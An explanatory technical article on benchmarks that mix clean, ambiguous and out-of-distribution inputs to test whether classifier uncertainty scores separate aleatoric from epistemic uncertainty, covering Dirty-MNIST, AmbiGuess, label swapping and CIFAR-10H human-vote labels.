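# Benchmarks that separate clean, ambiguous and out-of-distribution inputs to test classifier uncertainty

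## The three kinds of input and the two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are trained by fitting their numerical parameters to labelled examples and output a probability for each class. For an image of a handwritten digit, such a network might assign 0.97 to "4", 0.02 to "9" and 0.01 to the other eight digits combined. People who rely on classifiers would like to treat spread-out probabilities as a warning, but these can have two different causes. The input may fit several classes, or it may be unlike anything in the training data.

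Some benchmarks (standard tests for comparing methods) mix ordinary inputs, ambiguous inputs and inputs from a different source to check whether a classifier's uncertainty scores tell them apart. The best-known design comes from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021). It combines MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, with synthetic images that each resemble two digits at once and pictures of clothes and shoes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection in the same format.

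Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out class probabilities are. It is defined as H(p) = −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the probability of class c and the sum runs over all classes. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. A classifier that puts all its probability on one class has entropy 0. A two-way split of 0.99 and 0.01 has entropy 0.056, and an even two-way split has entropy ln 2 = 0.693. A digit classifier that spreads its probability evenly over all ten digits reaches the maximum, ln 10 = 2.303. Entropy depends only on the probability values, so it can't be used to determine which classes received the probability or why the network spread it over them.

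### Clean, ambiguous and out-of-distribution inputs

Suppose a digit classifier receives three images: a plain 4, a digit whose top is nearly closed so that it could be a 4 or a 9, and a picture of a shoe.

The plain 4 is a clean input. It comes from the training distribution, the source of the training examples, and has one evident label. The 4-or-9 is an ambiguous input. It also comes from the training distribution, but several labels have substantial probability. If a hundred competent people labelled it, perhaps fifty would write 4 and fifty 9. The shoe is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. It comes from a source the training data did not cover, and none of the ten digits is a correct label for it.

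Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, give a stricter formal definition, in which an input x is truly ambiguous if and only if P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c. Taken literally, this would include a digit that one reader in a million takes for something else, so "substantial" is the more useful word. In practice, they also set a threshold, keeping only those of their ambiguous test images whose two class probabilities differ by at most 0.25, which makes the most uneven split allowed 0.625 to 0.375. They also separate two cases that the term OOD covers here. A digit behind heavy visual noise may be unlike the training data and still have a correct label, whereas the shoe is what they call an invalid input because it has no correct label.

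Ambiguity in this sense is a property of the classification problem, not of any particular network. A badly trained network can split its probability evenly between classes even when the image is clearly a 4. To check how often high entropy reflects real ambiguity, Weiss and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf classifier on the 10,000 MNIST test images and inspected the 300 with the highest entropy. They judged only 18 of these potentially ambiguous. The rest included images with no valid label and ordinary digits about which the network was uncertain. They acknowledge that the selection was subjective, but 18 is so far below 300 that this doesn't matter much.

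### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the label that would remain however much training data the model had. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds on both questions, but they could look the word up in a dictionary, whereas no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land.

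A single probability cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. A coin known to be fair has a 1/2 probability of heads. So does a coin whose bias α is completely unknown, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, because the average of α over that range, ∫₀¹ α dα, is 1/2. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the epistemic part as having been "averaged out."

The same thing happens with an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task, whose predictions are averaged. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating such ensembles, describes the two extremes. If ten networks classify an image and all assign 0.5 to "4" and 0.5 to "9", their matching predictions indicate that the digit is unclear. If five assign all the probability to "4" and the other five assign it all to "9", each prediction is certain, and the disagreement among them indicates missing knowledge. The averaged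 prediction is 0.5 for each digit in both cases, with entropy 0.693, so a score must use something other than the average to separate them.

Aleatoric uncertainty is called "irreducible", but measuring more about each input can sometimes reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap along one measured feature but separate cleanly once a second is added. More examples with only the first feature would not have removed the overlap. However, the richer description of each input makes the model harder to fit, which raises epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on context. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) reaches a similar view from statistics, that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. The uncertainty in the 4-or-9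 example is therefore aleatoric relative to this image at this resolution, and a sharper scan might remove it.

### Mapping the inputs onto the uncertainties

In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) explains that the digit benchmark uses MNIST for inputs on which uncertainty should stay low, the ambiguous digits for aleatoric uncertainty, and the clothing images for epistemic uncertainty.

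| Input | Example | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | plain 4 | low | low |
| Ambiguous | 4 or 9 | high | low |
| OOD | shoe | no defined value | high |

This mapping is an assumption of the benchmark's design. The two uncertainties are inferred from an image's group, not measured for each image, and the inference can be wrong. A 4 in a rare handwriting style counts as clean even if the training set held almost nothing like it, which would make its epistemic uncertainty substantial. The digit that could be a 4 or a 9 has low epistemic uncertainty only if the training data contained plenty of such in-between digits. For a network trained only on tidy MNIST digits, it is both ambiguous and unfamiliar, which is why Mukhoti and colleagues put ambiguous digits in the training set as well as the test set.

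The empty cell in the table follows from the definition of conditional probability. Aleatoric uncertainty at x is the spread of p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x), and if the data source never produces x, p(x) = 0 and the fraction is undefined. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore treat aleatoric uncertainty as meaningful only for in-distribution inputs. A trained network still outputs ten probabilities for the shoe. Their entropy may well be low, but there is no correct value to compare it with. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes a small example in which a standard classifier's uncertainty peaks where two classes overlap and falls in regions with hardly any training data, so its predictions there are confident but unfounded.

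### Why the difference matters for action

A system can label the plain 4. For the image that could be a 4 or a 9, it can report both labels with their probabilities or ask for a better image. It should withhold judgement on the shoe. Mukhoti and colleagues propose a procedure that first checks whether the input is familiar and uses the entropy of the class probabilities only if it is, because those probabilities can't be trusted on an unfamiliar input.

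Weiss and colleagues consider a hypothetical network that looks for a type of cancer in ultrasound images. If the patient has an implant, and implants were rare in the training data, the network may mistake it for something relevant. A human expert would not, so the system should pass the image to one, and the expert's label can then be used in the next round of training. If the image is of a familiar kind but contains too little information, an expert could do no better, and the useful output is a probability that helps the patient decide about further tests. If the uploaded picture is not an ultrasound image, the system should raise an alert and not give even a probability. If these cases are confused, experts may spend time on images they cannot settle, or a patient may be given a "50% chance" that has no basis.

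The source of a classifier's uncertainty can matter when the classifier is able to decline, wait or collect information, and a system with a human behind it can usually do at least one of these. When it must answer immediately, the source seems irrelevant. Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute this argument to Bayesians, who hold that an agent in that position should act on its averaged probabilities. If those are split 0.5 to 0.5, the answer "4" is equally likely to be wrong whichever kind of uncertainty produced the split.

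Active learning is the clearest case of collecting information. A researcher starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool, trains a model, has an annotator label the examples from the pool that score as most uncertain, and trains again. Suppose the 4-or-9 comes up. The annotator writes "4", or perhaps "9", and the next digit of that kind is exactly as unclear as before. A few such labels are worth having, since the model must learn from somewhere that both answers occur, but after that each further label teaches little. Weiss and colleagues would give ambiguous inputs the lowest priority in active learning or leave them out. (They would give the same inputs high priority when the aim is to find a model's mistakes quickly, so the advice depends on the job.)

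A selection rule based on entropy favors ambiguous inputs, which is the opposite of what active learning needs. Mukhoti and colleagues showed this with a pool of 1,000 MNIST digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, in which entropy was a poor criterion for choosing inputs. Few real pools can be that imbalanced, so the experiment shows that the failure can occur but gives little indication of how large it usually is.

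### Why two groups are not enough

Most tests of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection use two groups of inputs. A typical pair is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Researchers train a classifier on CIFAR-10, compute an uncertainty score for test images from both datasets, and report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random SVHN image scores higher than a random CIFAR-10 image, with ties counted as half.

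A small calculation with the digit example shows the weakness. Suppose a score is 0.05 for every clean digit and 0.69 for every shoe and every ambiguous digit, such as a 4 that could be a 9. On clean digits against shoes, its AUROC is 1. If half of the in-distribution digits are ambiguous, a shoe still scores higher than every clean digit but the same as every ambiguous one, and the AUROC drops to ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. If the shoes score 0.60 instead, they score lower than every ambiguous digit and the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The quality of the classifier and the score is the same throughout. When a test contains almost no ambiguous inputs, any score that is high when the classifier is unsure looks like an OOD detector.

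Mukhoti and colleagues observe that when one of the two uncertainties is known to be low, the entropy of an averaged prediction is a good measure of the other. CIFAR-10 is curated and has little ambiguity, so a two-group test on it meets that condition. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, entropy scored 97.7%, slightly higher than the 97.2% for a measure of disagreement among the networks of an ensemble. Such a test is informative, but it shows less than its users tend to assume. The MNIST test set has the same limitation because it contains only a handful of ambiguous digits.

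This practice was widespread. In an appendix, Mukhoti and colleagues list ten papers on OOD detection and uncertainty from 2016 to 2020. All ten used confidence or entropy as the OOD score, two also tried a measure of ensemble disagreement, and none examined whether ambiguous inputs could be mistaken for OOD ones. The list is a sample chosen by researchers with an argument to support, but it includes several of the field's standard references.

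### A short history

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* traces the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to two interpretations of probability, the first as the stable frequency of an event and the second as a degree of belief. Hora in 1996, and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen in 2009, proposed dividing total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Senge and colleagues introduced the terms to machine learning in 2014.

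In deep learning the standard reference is Kendall and Gal (2017), *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*. They trained networks to estimate depth in photographs and to label every pixel of a scene, measuring aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. In the depth task, average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 2.78 as the training set grew from a quarter of its full size to the whole, and rose to 4.87 on images from an unrelated indoor collection. Aleatoric variance hardly changed. They concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data, but their own pixel-labelling results do not fit that conclusion well. When a network trained on road scenes was tested on the indoor images, its aleatoric entropy more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, although its epistemic measure rose far more, almost ninefold.

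The 2021 preprint by Mukhoti and colleagues mainly presented a way to obtain both uncertainties from a single network with little computation. They made Dirty-MNIST, which combines MNIST with ambiguous digits (Ambiguous-MNIST), to illustrate a problem that did not show up in curated data. Weiss and colleagues soon objected that Dirty-MNIST was unsuitable as a general benchmark because uncertainty scores had been used to select its images, and they released their own ambiguous versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

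Other researchers still adopted Dirty-MNIST. *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (2022) used all three groups to test a method for sorting doubtful predictions by cause. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025), which itself uses the dataset, calls it the "primary community standard" for networks that represent their parameters as probability distributions. *probly* (2026), which reviews uncertainty benchmarks more broadly, names the evaluation by Mucsányi and colleagues as the most prominent work on separating the two uncertainties.

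Papers that report results on Dirty-MNIST may not have run the same test, because they define the dataset differently. Mukhoti and colleagues use the name for the digits alone, while Klein and *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* also include the Fashion-MNIST images. The original description gives a test set of 20,000 digits, half of them ambiguous, but *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) reports 70,000, of which 60,000 are ambiguous.

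## Making ambiguous inputs synthetically

MNIST contains too few digits that could belong to two classes to form a test group, so researchers who want thousands of them have to make them. They can generate new images that lie between classes, or keep the existing images and make the labels inconsistent. Both methods require a "true" probability for each label, which in the synthetic sets described here comes from a neural network or from a deliberate random change to the labels.

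### The Ambiguous-MNIST recipe

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues published the code for Ambiguous-MNIST as an annotated notebook. They wanted images that a person would recognise as a digit without being certain which digit.

Their generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and this encoder reduces them to a point in a space of 32 dimensions. More exactly, it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each dimension, and during training the decoder receives a random point drawn from the corresponding normal distribution. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction error and a second term,

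−½ Σ (1 + ln σ² − μ² − σ²),

where the sum runs over the 32 dimensions. This term is zero when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1, and it grows as the encodings move away from those values. It therefore keeps the encodings of all the digits close together, with few empty regions between them. A point halfway between a 4 and a 9 will usually decode to a single digit-like shape, whereas averaging the pixels of the two images would give two faint digits laid over each other.

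The program picks two, three or four different classes at a time and draws one training image of each. If it picks 4 and 9, the encoder gives the mean vectors μ₄ and μ₉. The program then draws random weights that add up to 1, say 0.55 and 0.45, and passes z = 0.55 μ₄ + 0.45 μ₉ to the decoder, which might produce a 4 whose top is nearly closed. The program makes 64 mixtures from each group of digits and adjusts their brightness and contrast, using constants that the researchers tuned by hand until the grey levels closely matched those of MNIST. They also tried decoding random points in the 32-dimensional space, but thought the mixtures of real digits looked much better.

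Many of these mixtures are plain digits, and others don't resemble any digit. To filter these out, Mukhoti and colleagues trained five LeNets, which are small, early image classifiers, on MNIST. For each image, they computed the entropy of the five networks' averaged prediction and subtracted the average entropy of the separate predictions. The difference is the mutual information, which is close to zero when the networks output similar probabilities. They kept an image if its mutual information was at most 0.05 nats and the entropy of its averaged prediction was at least 0.05 nats.

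The table shows how this works for two images that could each be a 4 or a 9. The probabilities are invented, and each network assigns its remaining probability to "9".

| Image | Probability of "4" from the five networks | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.50, 0.60, 0.55, 0.45, 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.678 | 0.010 |
| Rejected | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.506 | 0.182 |

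When the average is an even split, the networks can differ from it by roughly 0.16 in either direction and the image will still pass the threshold. The filter has almost no effect on images with very low entropy, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average. An image at the lower limit of 0.05 nats passes automatically, even if its uncertainty comes entirely from disagreement among the networks.

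The program continues until it has about 4.2 million images. Most are barely ambiguous, with about 97% having an entropy below 0.442 nats (summed from the counts printed in the notebook). To widen the range, the program divides the images into 50 entropy bands and draws from each in proportion to the fifth root of the number of images it holds. A band with 32 times as many images as another supplies only twice as many.

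Finally, the program draws ten labels for each selected image from the ensemble's averaged prediction. The 4-or-9 image with an average of 0.55 for "4" would receive five or six "4" labels on average, and "9" for the rest. The program adds the image to the dataset ten times, once with each drawn label. A network trained on those ten copies minimises its loss by predicting the proportions of the labels.

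### What the paper describes and what the package contains

The downloadable dataset differs from the one described in the paper. In the paper, Mukhoti and colleagues describe every image as a mixture of two digits and report 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The package documentation, *DDU's Dirty-MNIST* by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, instead lists 6,000 unique training images with ten labels each, stored as 60,000 image-label pairs. The test set has the same structure.

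| | Paper | Notebook and package |
|---|---|---|
| Classes mixed in one image | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Training set | 60,000 images | 6,000 images with 10 labels each |
| Test set | 10,000 images | 6,000 images with 10 labels each |
| Balancing by entropy | within each class | across all classes together |
| Random noise added to pixels | not mentioned | standard deviation 0.05 by default |

The package's format explains why the test set in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* has 70,000 digits. Six out of seven of its entries are ambiguous, compared with half in the paper's version, so any result averaged over the whole set depends mainly on the ambiguous digits. The larger number also exaggerates how much evidence the set contains, because entries that share an image are not independent tests. Error bars that treat ten such entries as independent could be too narrow by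 a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2.

The added noise is meant for active learning, where a selection method could otherwise gain an unfair advantage by detecting and skipping copies. Mukhoti and colleagues also warn users to split the data only at multiples of ten, because other splits put copies of one image on both sides.

However, some images are duplicated beyond the intended ten copies. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports removing 1,392 duplicates from the 12,000 images in a version with one entry per image and no added noise, leaving 10,608. The duplicates may come from the notebook's code, which can draw the same image repeatedly within each entropy band. It sends the first half of the draws to the training set and the second half to the test set.

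In the notebook's counts, only 26 candidate images fall in the highest entropy bands, between 1.4 and 1.6 nats, yet the test set has 156 entries above 1.406 nats. Those entries must be copies of at most 26 images, most of which probably also occur in the training set. They make up less than 3% of the test set, so they have little effect on overall averages. But a result for the most ambiguous digits alone would be very weak evidence of how a network handles images it has not seen.

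### How ambiguous the images are

The notebook prints a histogram of the entropies of 6,024 test images, 24 more than the final set contains. The counts in the table below come from that histogram, and the percentages and equivalent two-class splits are calculated from it.

| Entropy of the averaged prediction (nats) | Equivalent split between two classes | Test images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
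| 0.05 to 0.147 | 99/1 to 97/3 | 1,025 | 17% |
| 0.147 to 0.4375 | 97/3 to 84/16 | 2,182 | 36% |
| 0.4375 to 0.728 | 84/16 to 50/50 | 1,291 | 21% |
| 0.728 to 1.6 | impossible with two classes | 1,526 | 25% |

The first two rows contain 3,207 of the 6,024 images, or 53%. So for more than half of the "ambiguous" test images, the ensemble gives at least 84% of the probability to a single digit. If it spreads the rest over several digits, the leading digit needs an even larger share to keep the entropy below 0.4375. For the 17% of images in the first row, the leading digit gets about 97% or more of the probability, and most readers would probably call these images clean.

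Drawing ten labels hides some of the remaining ambiguity. An image with class probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting ten identical labels. If we apply this calculation to the whole histogram and treat every image that could be a two-class split as one, about 31% of images would get ten identical labels. This probably accounts for most of the 37% of Ambiguous-MNIST inputs that Weiss and colleagues found to have non-ambiguous labels. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues provide a variant of the dataset that avoids this problem by giving each image a soft label, which is a probability distribution over the classes.

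At the other end, a quarter of the images have an entropy above 0.728 nats. An even split between two digits has an entropy of 0.693, so these images must have substantial probability on at least three digits. They also come from a narrower selection of digits. The notebook averages the predictions for the training images in each entropy range and computes the entropy of the average, which would be 2.303 if all ten digits were equally common. This entropy is 2.26 in the lowest fifth of the range and 1.85 in the highest, which is about as varied as six equally common digits.

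Mukhoti and colleagues deliberately chose this wide range, which suits their aim of showing that in-distribution digits can have any level of entropy. It is less suitable for testing how well a score separates ambiguous digits from clean ones. Even a perfect measure of ambiguity would rank a 98/2 image close to ordinary MNIST digits, some of which are slightly ambiguous themselves, so its AUROC could be below 1 because of how the ambiguous group was put together.

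### The circularity objection

Weiss and colleagues consider it circular to compare uncertainty scores on images selected partly by using such scores. They argue that the ambiguity in these images may be unusually easy to detect with methods similar to the selection method, and unusually hard to detect with other methods.

The ensemble affects Ambiguous-MNIST at two points, beginning with the selection of images. The recipe removes every image for which a LeNet ensemble had a mutual information above 0.05, so the test lacks any ambiguous digits that ensembles handle badly. This largely guarantees a favourable result when a researcher tests whether a LeNet ensemble's mutual information stays low on ambiguous digits, as it should. The filter doesn't directly favour a score that measures how close an image's internal representation is to those of the training images.

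The ensemble also supplies the label probabilities. Suppose people would divide evenly between "4" and "9" on some image, but the LeNets give "4" an average probability of 0.84. Log loss, a common way to grade predicted probabilities, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the dataset's label. With labels drawn from the LeNets' average, a new network that outputs 0.5 for each digit has an expected loss of 0.693. A network that reproduces the LeNets' 0.84 has an expected loss of 0.440 and would rank higher, although the first network matches people's even split.

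Mukhoti and colleagues address the concern in the appendix to their paper. They discarded the networks that had selected the images and trained new ones. The ambiguous images had high entropy whichever architecture they used, including LeNet and the larger VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

This makes it unlikely that the images are a peculiarity of five particular networks, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the new networks were trained on Dirty-MNIST, which includes ambiguous images with labels drawn from the discarded ensemble. If a picture appears in the training data with six labels of "4" and four of "9", a network that fits the data will output roughly 0.6 and 0.4, whatever the picture looks like. The notebook's similar check with five retrained LeNets has the same weakness.

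Weiss and colleagues provide better evidence in an experiment comparing the two datasets. They trained four architectures on ordinary MNIST alone, so none had learned from the ensemble's labels. The average entropy was 0.68 on Ambiguous-MNIST and 0.11 on the standard MNIST test set. On the ambiguous digits, it ranged from 0.34 for a DenseNet to 1.16 for a simple fully connected network, but for all four architectures it was at least three times as high as on the clean digits. The images therefore produce uncertainty in networks that had no part in making them. Some of that uncertainty may come from unfamiliarity with generated images, since these networks had only seen real digits.

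Neither experiment shows that people would find the images ambiguous or that the label probabilities are right, and training new networks does not restore the images that the filter removed. These problems matter less for the dataset's original purpose. Mukhoti and colleagues introduced it to show that ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing can have similar softmax entropy, which requires only some in-distribution images with high entropy. Weiss and colleagues accept that it is valuable for that purpose. The objection is much stronger when a paper uses the dataset to rank an ensemble slightly above a different kind of method, because the filter alone could have produced the difference.

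### A generator that uses no uncertainty score

Weiss and colleagues designed their own generator, AmbiGuess, to avoid this dependence. It also mixes classes in the compressed space of an autoencoder, but it uses a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes so that no third class can lie between them. Weiss and colleagues show an example of this problem in a single space containing all ten digits, where the straight line from the 0s to the 7s passes through the 4s, so a point in the middle decodes to an ordinary 4. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and they trained 20 autoencoders per pair, or 900 for each dataset.

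Each autoencoder compresses images to two dimensions. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the encoded images from points drawn from two chosen normal distributions, one for each class. The encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable, which pushes each class's encodings towards its chosen distribution. If the centres are at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1, the 4s gather around one and the 9s around the other. Few real digits lie near (0, 0), and points there decode to images between the two classes.

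The discriminator also provides the labels. For a point in the gap, it outputs one value for "4" and another for "9", and the program scales them to add up to 1. Values of 0.30 and 0.25, for example, would give a label of 0.545 for "4" and 0.455 for "9".

To choose points, the program divides the gap into a grid and computes the label at the centre of each cell. It discards cells where the two probabilities differ too much, and samples most often from cells where a small movement changes the decoded image a lot, to avoid producing many near-identical images. A final filter limits the difference between the two probabilities to 0.25 for test images and 0.4 for training images. The most uneven split allowed in the test set has an entropy of 0.66 nats, and at most a third of the Ambiguous-MNIST test images have an entropy that high. This is consistent with the comparison in *An Assessment of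 Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, which found higher label entropy in the Weiss set and a broader spread in the Mukhoti set.

The release differs from the paper here too. The paper gives 20,000 ambiguous training images for each dataset, but Weiss, Gómez and Tonella's *Mnist-Ambiguous*, the page for the released digits, lists 10,000 ambiguous images for training and 10,000 for testing.

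#### How Weiss and colleagues checked the images

Weiss and colleagues kept an autoencoder only if its discriminator performed close to chance (40% to 60% accuracy) at distinguishing encoded images from random points, and gave the correct class the higher probability for more than 90% of real images. The second check covers only ordinary images. The method deliberately leaves the gap between the classes almost empty, so the discriminator had few real examples there, and its label probabilities in the gap are extrapolations. AmbiGuess doesn't use an uncertainty score, but its "ground truth" still comes from a neural network that nobody has calibrated against human judgement.

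They then tested the finished datasets on four classifier architectures. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose label is the classifier's most likely class, and top-2 accuracy is the share whose label is among its two most likely classes. They introduced top-pair accuracy, which is the share of images for which the two most likely classes are exactly the two that the generator mixed. The table gives averages over the four architectures.

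| Ambiguous test set | Training data | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-pair | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiGuess digits | clean and ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.22 |
| AmbiGuess digits | clean only | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| AmbiGuess clothing | clean and ambiguous | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| AmbiGuess clothing | clean only | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | clean and ambiguous | 0.72 | 0.91 | – | 0.88 |
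| Ambiguous-MNIST | clean only | 0.65 | 0.85 | – | 0.68 |

Weiss and colleagues conclude that their AmbiGuess digits are clearly better than Ambiguous-MNIST because of their lower top-1 accuracy, higher top-2 accuracy and higher entropy. Much of this difference follows from how the datasets were designed. Ambiguous-MNIST contains 97/3 images, which raise its top-1 accuracy, and images that could be three or more digits, which lower its top-2 accuracy. AmbiGuess excludes both. The results show that AmbiGuess images are more evenly split between two classes, but not that their label probabilities are more accurate.

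Higher entropy on the AmbiGuess digits does not always mean a better match to their labels. Two of the stronger classifiers, the DenseNet and ResNet-50, averaged 0.96 and 0.99. This suggests that entropy was measured in bits, because an even two-way split has an entropy of 1 bit but only 0.693 nats. The overall average of 1.22 is above the two-way maximum in either unit. The two simpler classifiers, at 1.48 and 1.45, raise it by spreading probability over digits that the generator did not mix.

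The largest differences in the table come from the training data. For classifiers trained on clean digits alone, top-pair accuracy on the AmbiGuess digits falls from 0.95 to 0.32. This is well above the 1 in 45 expected from guessing, but these classifiers still usually fail to identify the intended pair. Many of the images are evidently unlike their training data as well as ambiguous, which is why Weiss and colleagues recommend adding ambiguous images to the training data. On Ambiguous-MNIST, top-2 accuracy falls only from 0.91 to 0.85. The filter that makes that dataset circular probably helps, since it kept only images on which MNIST-trained networks gave similar predictions.

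#### Limits on realism

Weiss and colleagues also looked through 300 randomly chosen images from each test set. Among the digits, they found convincing combinations, such as an 8 that could be a 3, and only a few clearly bad ones. One bad example is a plain 0 with a barely visible slanted line inside it, which was enough for the discriminator to assign a high probability to "1". In another image, between 1 and 4, only someone who knows what to look for can see both digits, and others might consider it invalid. Weiss and colleagues knew how the images had been made, and they leave a comparison by independent human judges to future work.

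The clothing images are less realistic than the digits. A handwritten digit can fall between a 4 and a 9, but most pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes have no real object between them. AmbiGuess typically overlays two items and weakens the features they do not share. In one picture that combines a shoe and a bag, the tip of the shoe and the lower corners of the bag have almost disappeared. In another, an ankle boot is so dominant that most people would see only the boot. On the dataset's page, Weiss, Gómez and Tonella warn users that the images do not resemble real-world photographs. A classifier could learn to recognise overlays and assign them high entropy without getting better at handling real garments that are hard to classify.

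Adding classes makes the problem worse, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. A task with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs. Weiss and colleagues would train autoencoders only for plausible pairs, such as a pick-up truck and an SUV, and leave out pairs such as an SUV and a bicycle. Someone would have to choose the plausible pairs, and that choice would determine which kinds of ambiguity the benchmark contains.

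### Swapping labels in CIFAR

Kotelevskii and colleagues added aleatoric uncertainty to CIFAR by deliberately swapping some of the labels and leaving the images unchanged. Suppose a researcher swaps each "cat" or "dog" label for the other with probability q. If the original labels were correct, the right prediction for a photograph of a cat is then 1 − q for "cat" and q for "dog". The entropy of this prediction is 0.325 nats at q = 0.1 and reaches the two-class maximum of 0.693 at q = 0.5.

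This avoids several problems with generated images. The researcher sets the label probabilities, so they don't depend on a neural network's outputs in a region where it had little training data. The researcher also doesn't use an ensemble to choose which images to include. The photographs come from the same source as the rest of the dataset, so the change doesn't make them less familiar, and unusual image content can't explain a rise in an epistemic uncertainty score on the affected classes.

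However, the uncertainty now comes from the labelling procedure and is no longer visible in the image. A person could easily recognise the cat, and a sharper photograph would not help. If the swapping probability is the same for every cat and dog, a classifier only needs to recognise the animal and learn how often its label is wrong. It never has to detect that one picture is harder to read than another, which is the main difficulty with a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Label swapping is a good test of whether a classifier can learn known label frequencies, but it provides little evidence of whether the classifier can recognise an image that people would find ambiguous.

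## Finding ambiguous inputs through human disagreement

Researchers can also look for ambiguity in inputs that already exist. They ask many people to give each image one label, then use each class's share of the votes as its probability. These probabilities form a soft label based on human judgement instead of a neural network's output. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) argues that people are the natural source of these probabilities because nobody can measure a photograph's true label probabilities directly.

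### From votes to entropy

Suppose 50 people label a small, blurry photograph, and 40 choose "cat" and 10 choose "dog". The soft label is 40/50 = 0.80 for "cat" and 10/50 = 0.20 for "dog", and its entropy is −0.80 ln 0.80 − 0.20 ln 0.20 = 0.500 nats. If two of the ten had chosen "frog" instead, the soft label would be 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, with an entropy of 0.600 nats. Changing two of the 50 votes therefore raises the entropy by a fifth. Nobody can tell from the counts whether those two people thought the animal was a frog or clicked the wrong button.

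Peterson and colleagues collected votes like these for all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set and released them as CIFAR-10H. They recruited 2,571 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each person labelled 200 images by clicking one of the ten class names. After they removed 14 people who failed attention checks, 511,400 votes remained, between 47 and 63 per image.

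They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images measure only 32 × 32 pixels. People rarely disagree about sharp photographs of objects from clearly different classes, so a sharper dataset would have needed many more votes to reveal disagreement. Even at this resolution, most images are easy. *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that on average 95% of the votes for an image agree with its most popular class. It also reports that among photographs CIFAR-10 labels "cat", the share of people who chose "cat" ranges from 100% to 4%, and for a few of them the majority chose "dog", "frog" or "deer".

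### How many votes an image needs

Few datasets have 50 votes per image. The table below shows the effect of having fewer votes when the true split is 80/20, which gives a true entropy of 0.500 nats. The figures follow from the binomial distribution, assuming independent votes.

| Votes | Chance that all votes agree | Average observed entropy | Shortfall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
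| 3 | 52% | 0.306 | 39% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.443 | 11% | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.490 | 2% | 0.08 |

With three votes, the estimated entropy is either 0, if everyone agrees, or 0.637, if the votes split two to one. Neither value is close to the true entropy. A split has probability 0.48, so the average estimate is 0.48 × 0.637 = 0.306.

The average observed entropy is too low for any number of votes. The vote shares are correct on average, but entropy rises more and more slowly as a split becomes more even, so errors in the two directions don't cancel. If ten people split nine to one, the observed entropy is 0.325, which is 0.175 too low. If they split seven to three, it is 0.611, which is 0.110 too high. The Miller–Madow correction, a standard remedy, adds (k − 1)/2n to the observed entropy, where k is the number of classes with at least one vote and n is the number of votes. For ten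 votes, it raises the average from 0.443 to 0.488. But it adds nothing when the votes for an image are unanimous, and for three votes the corrected average is still only 0.386.

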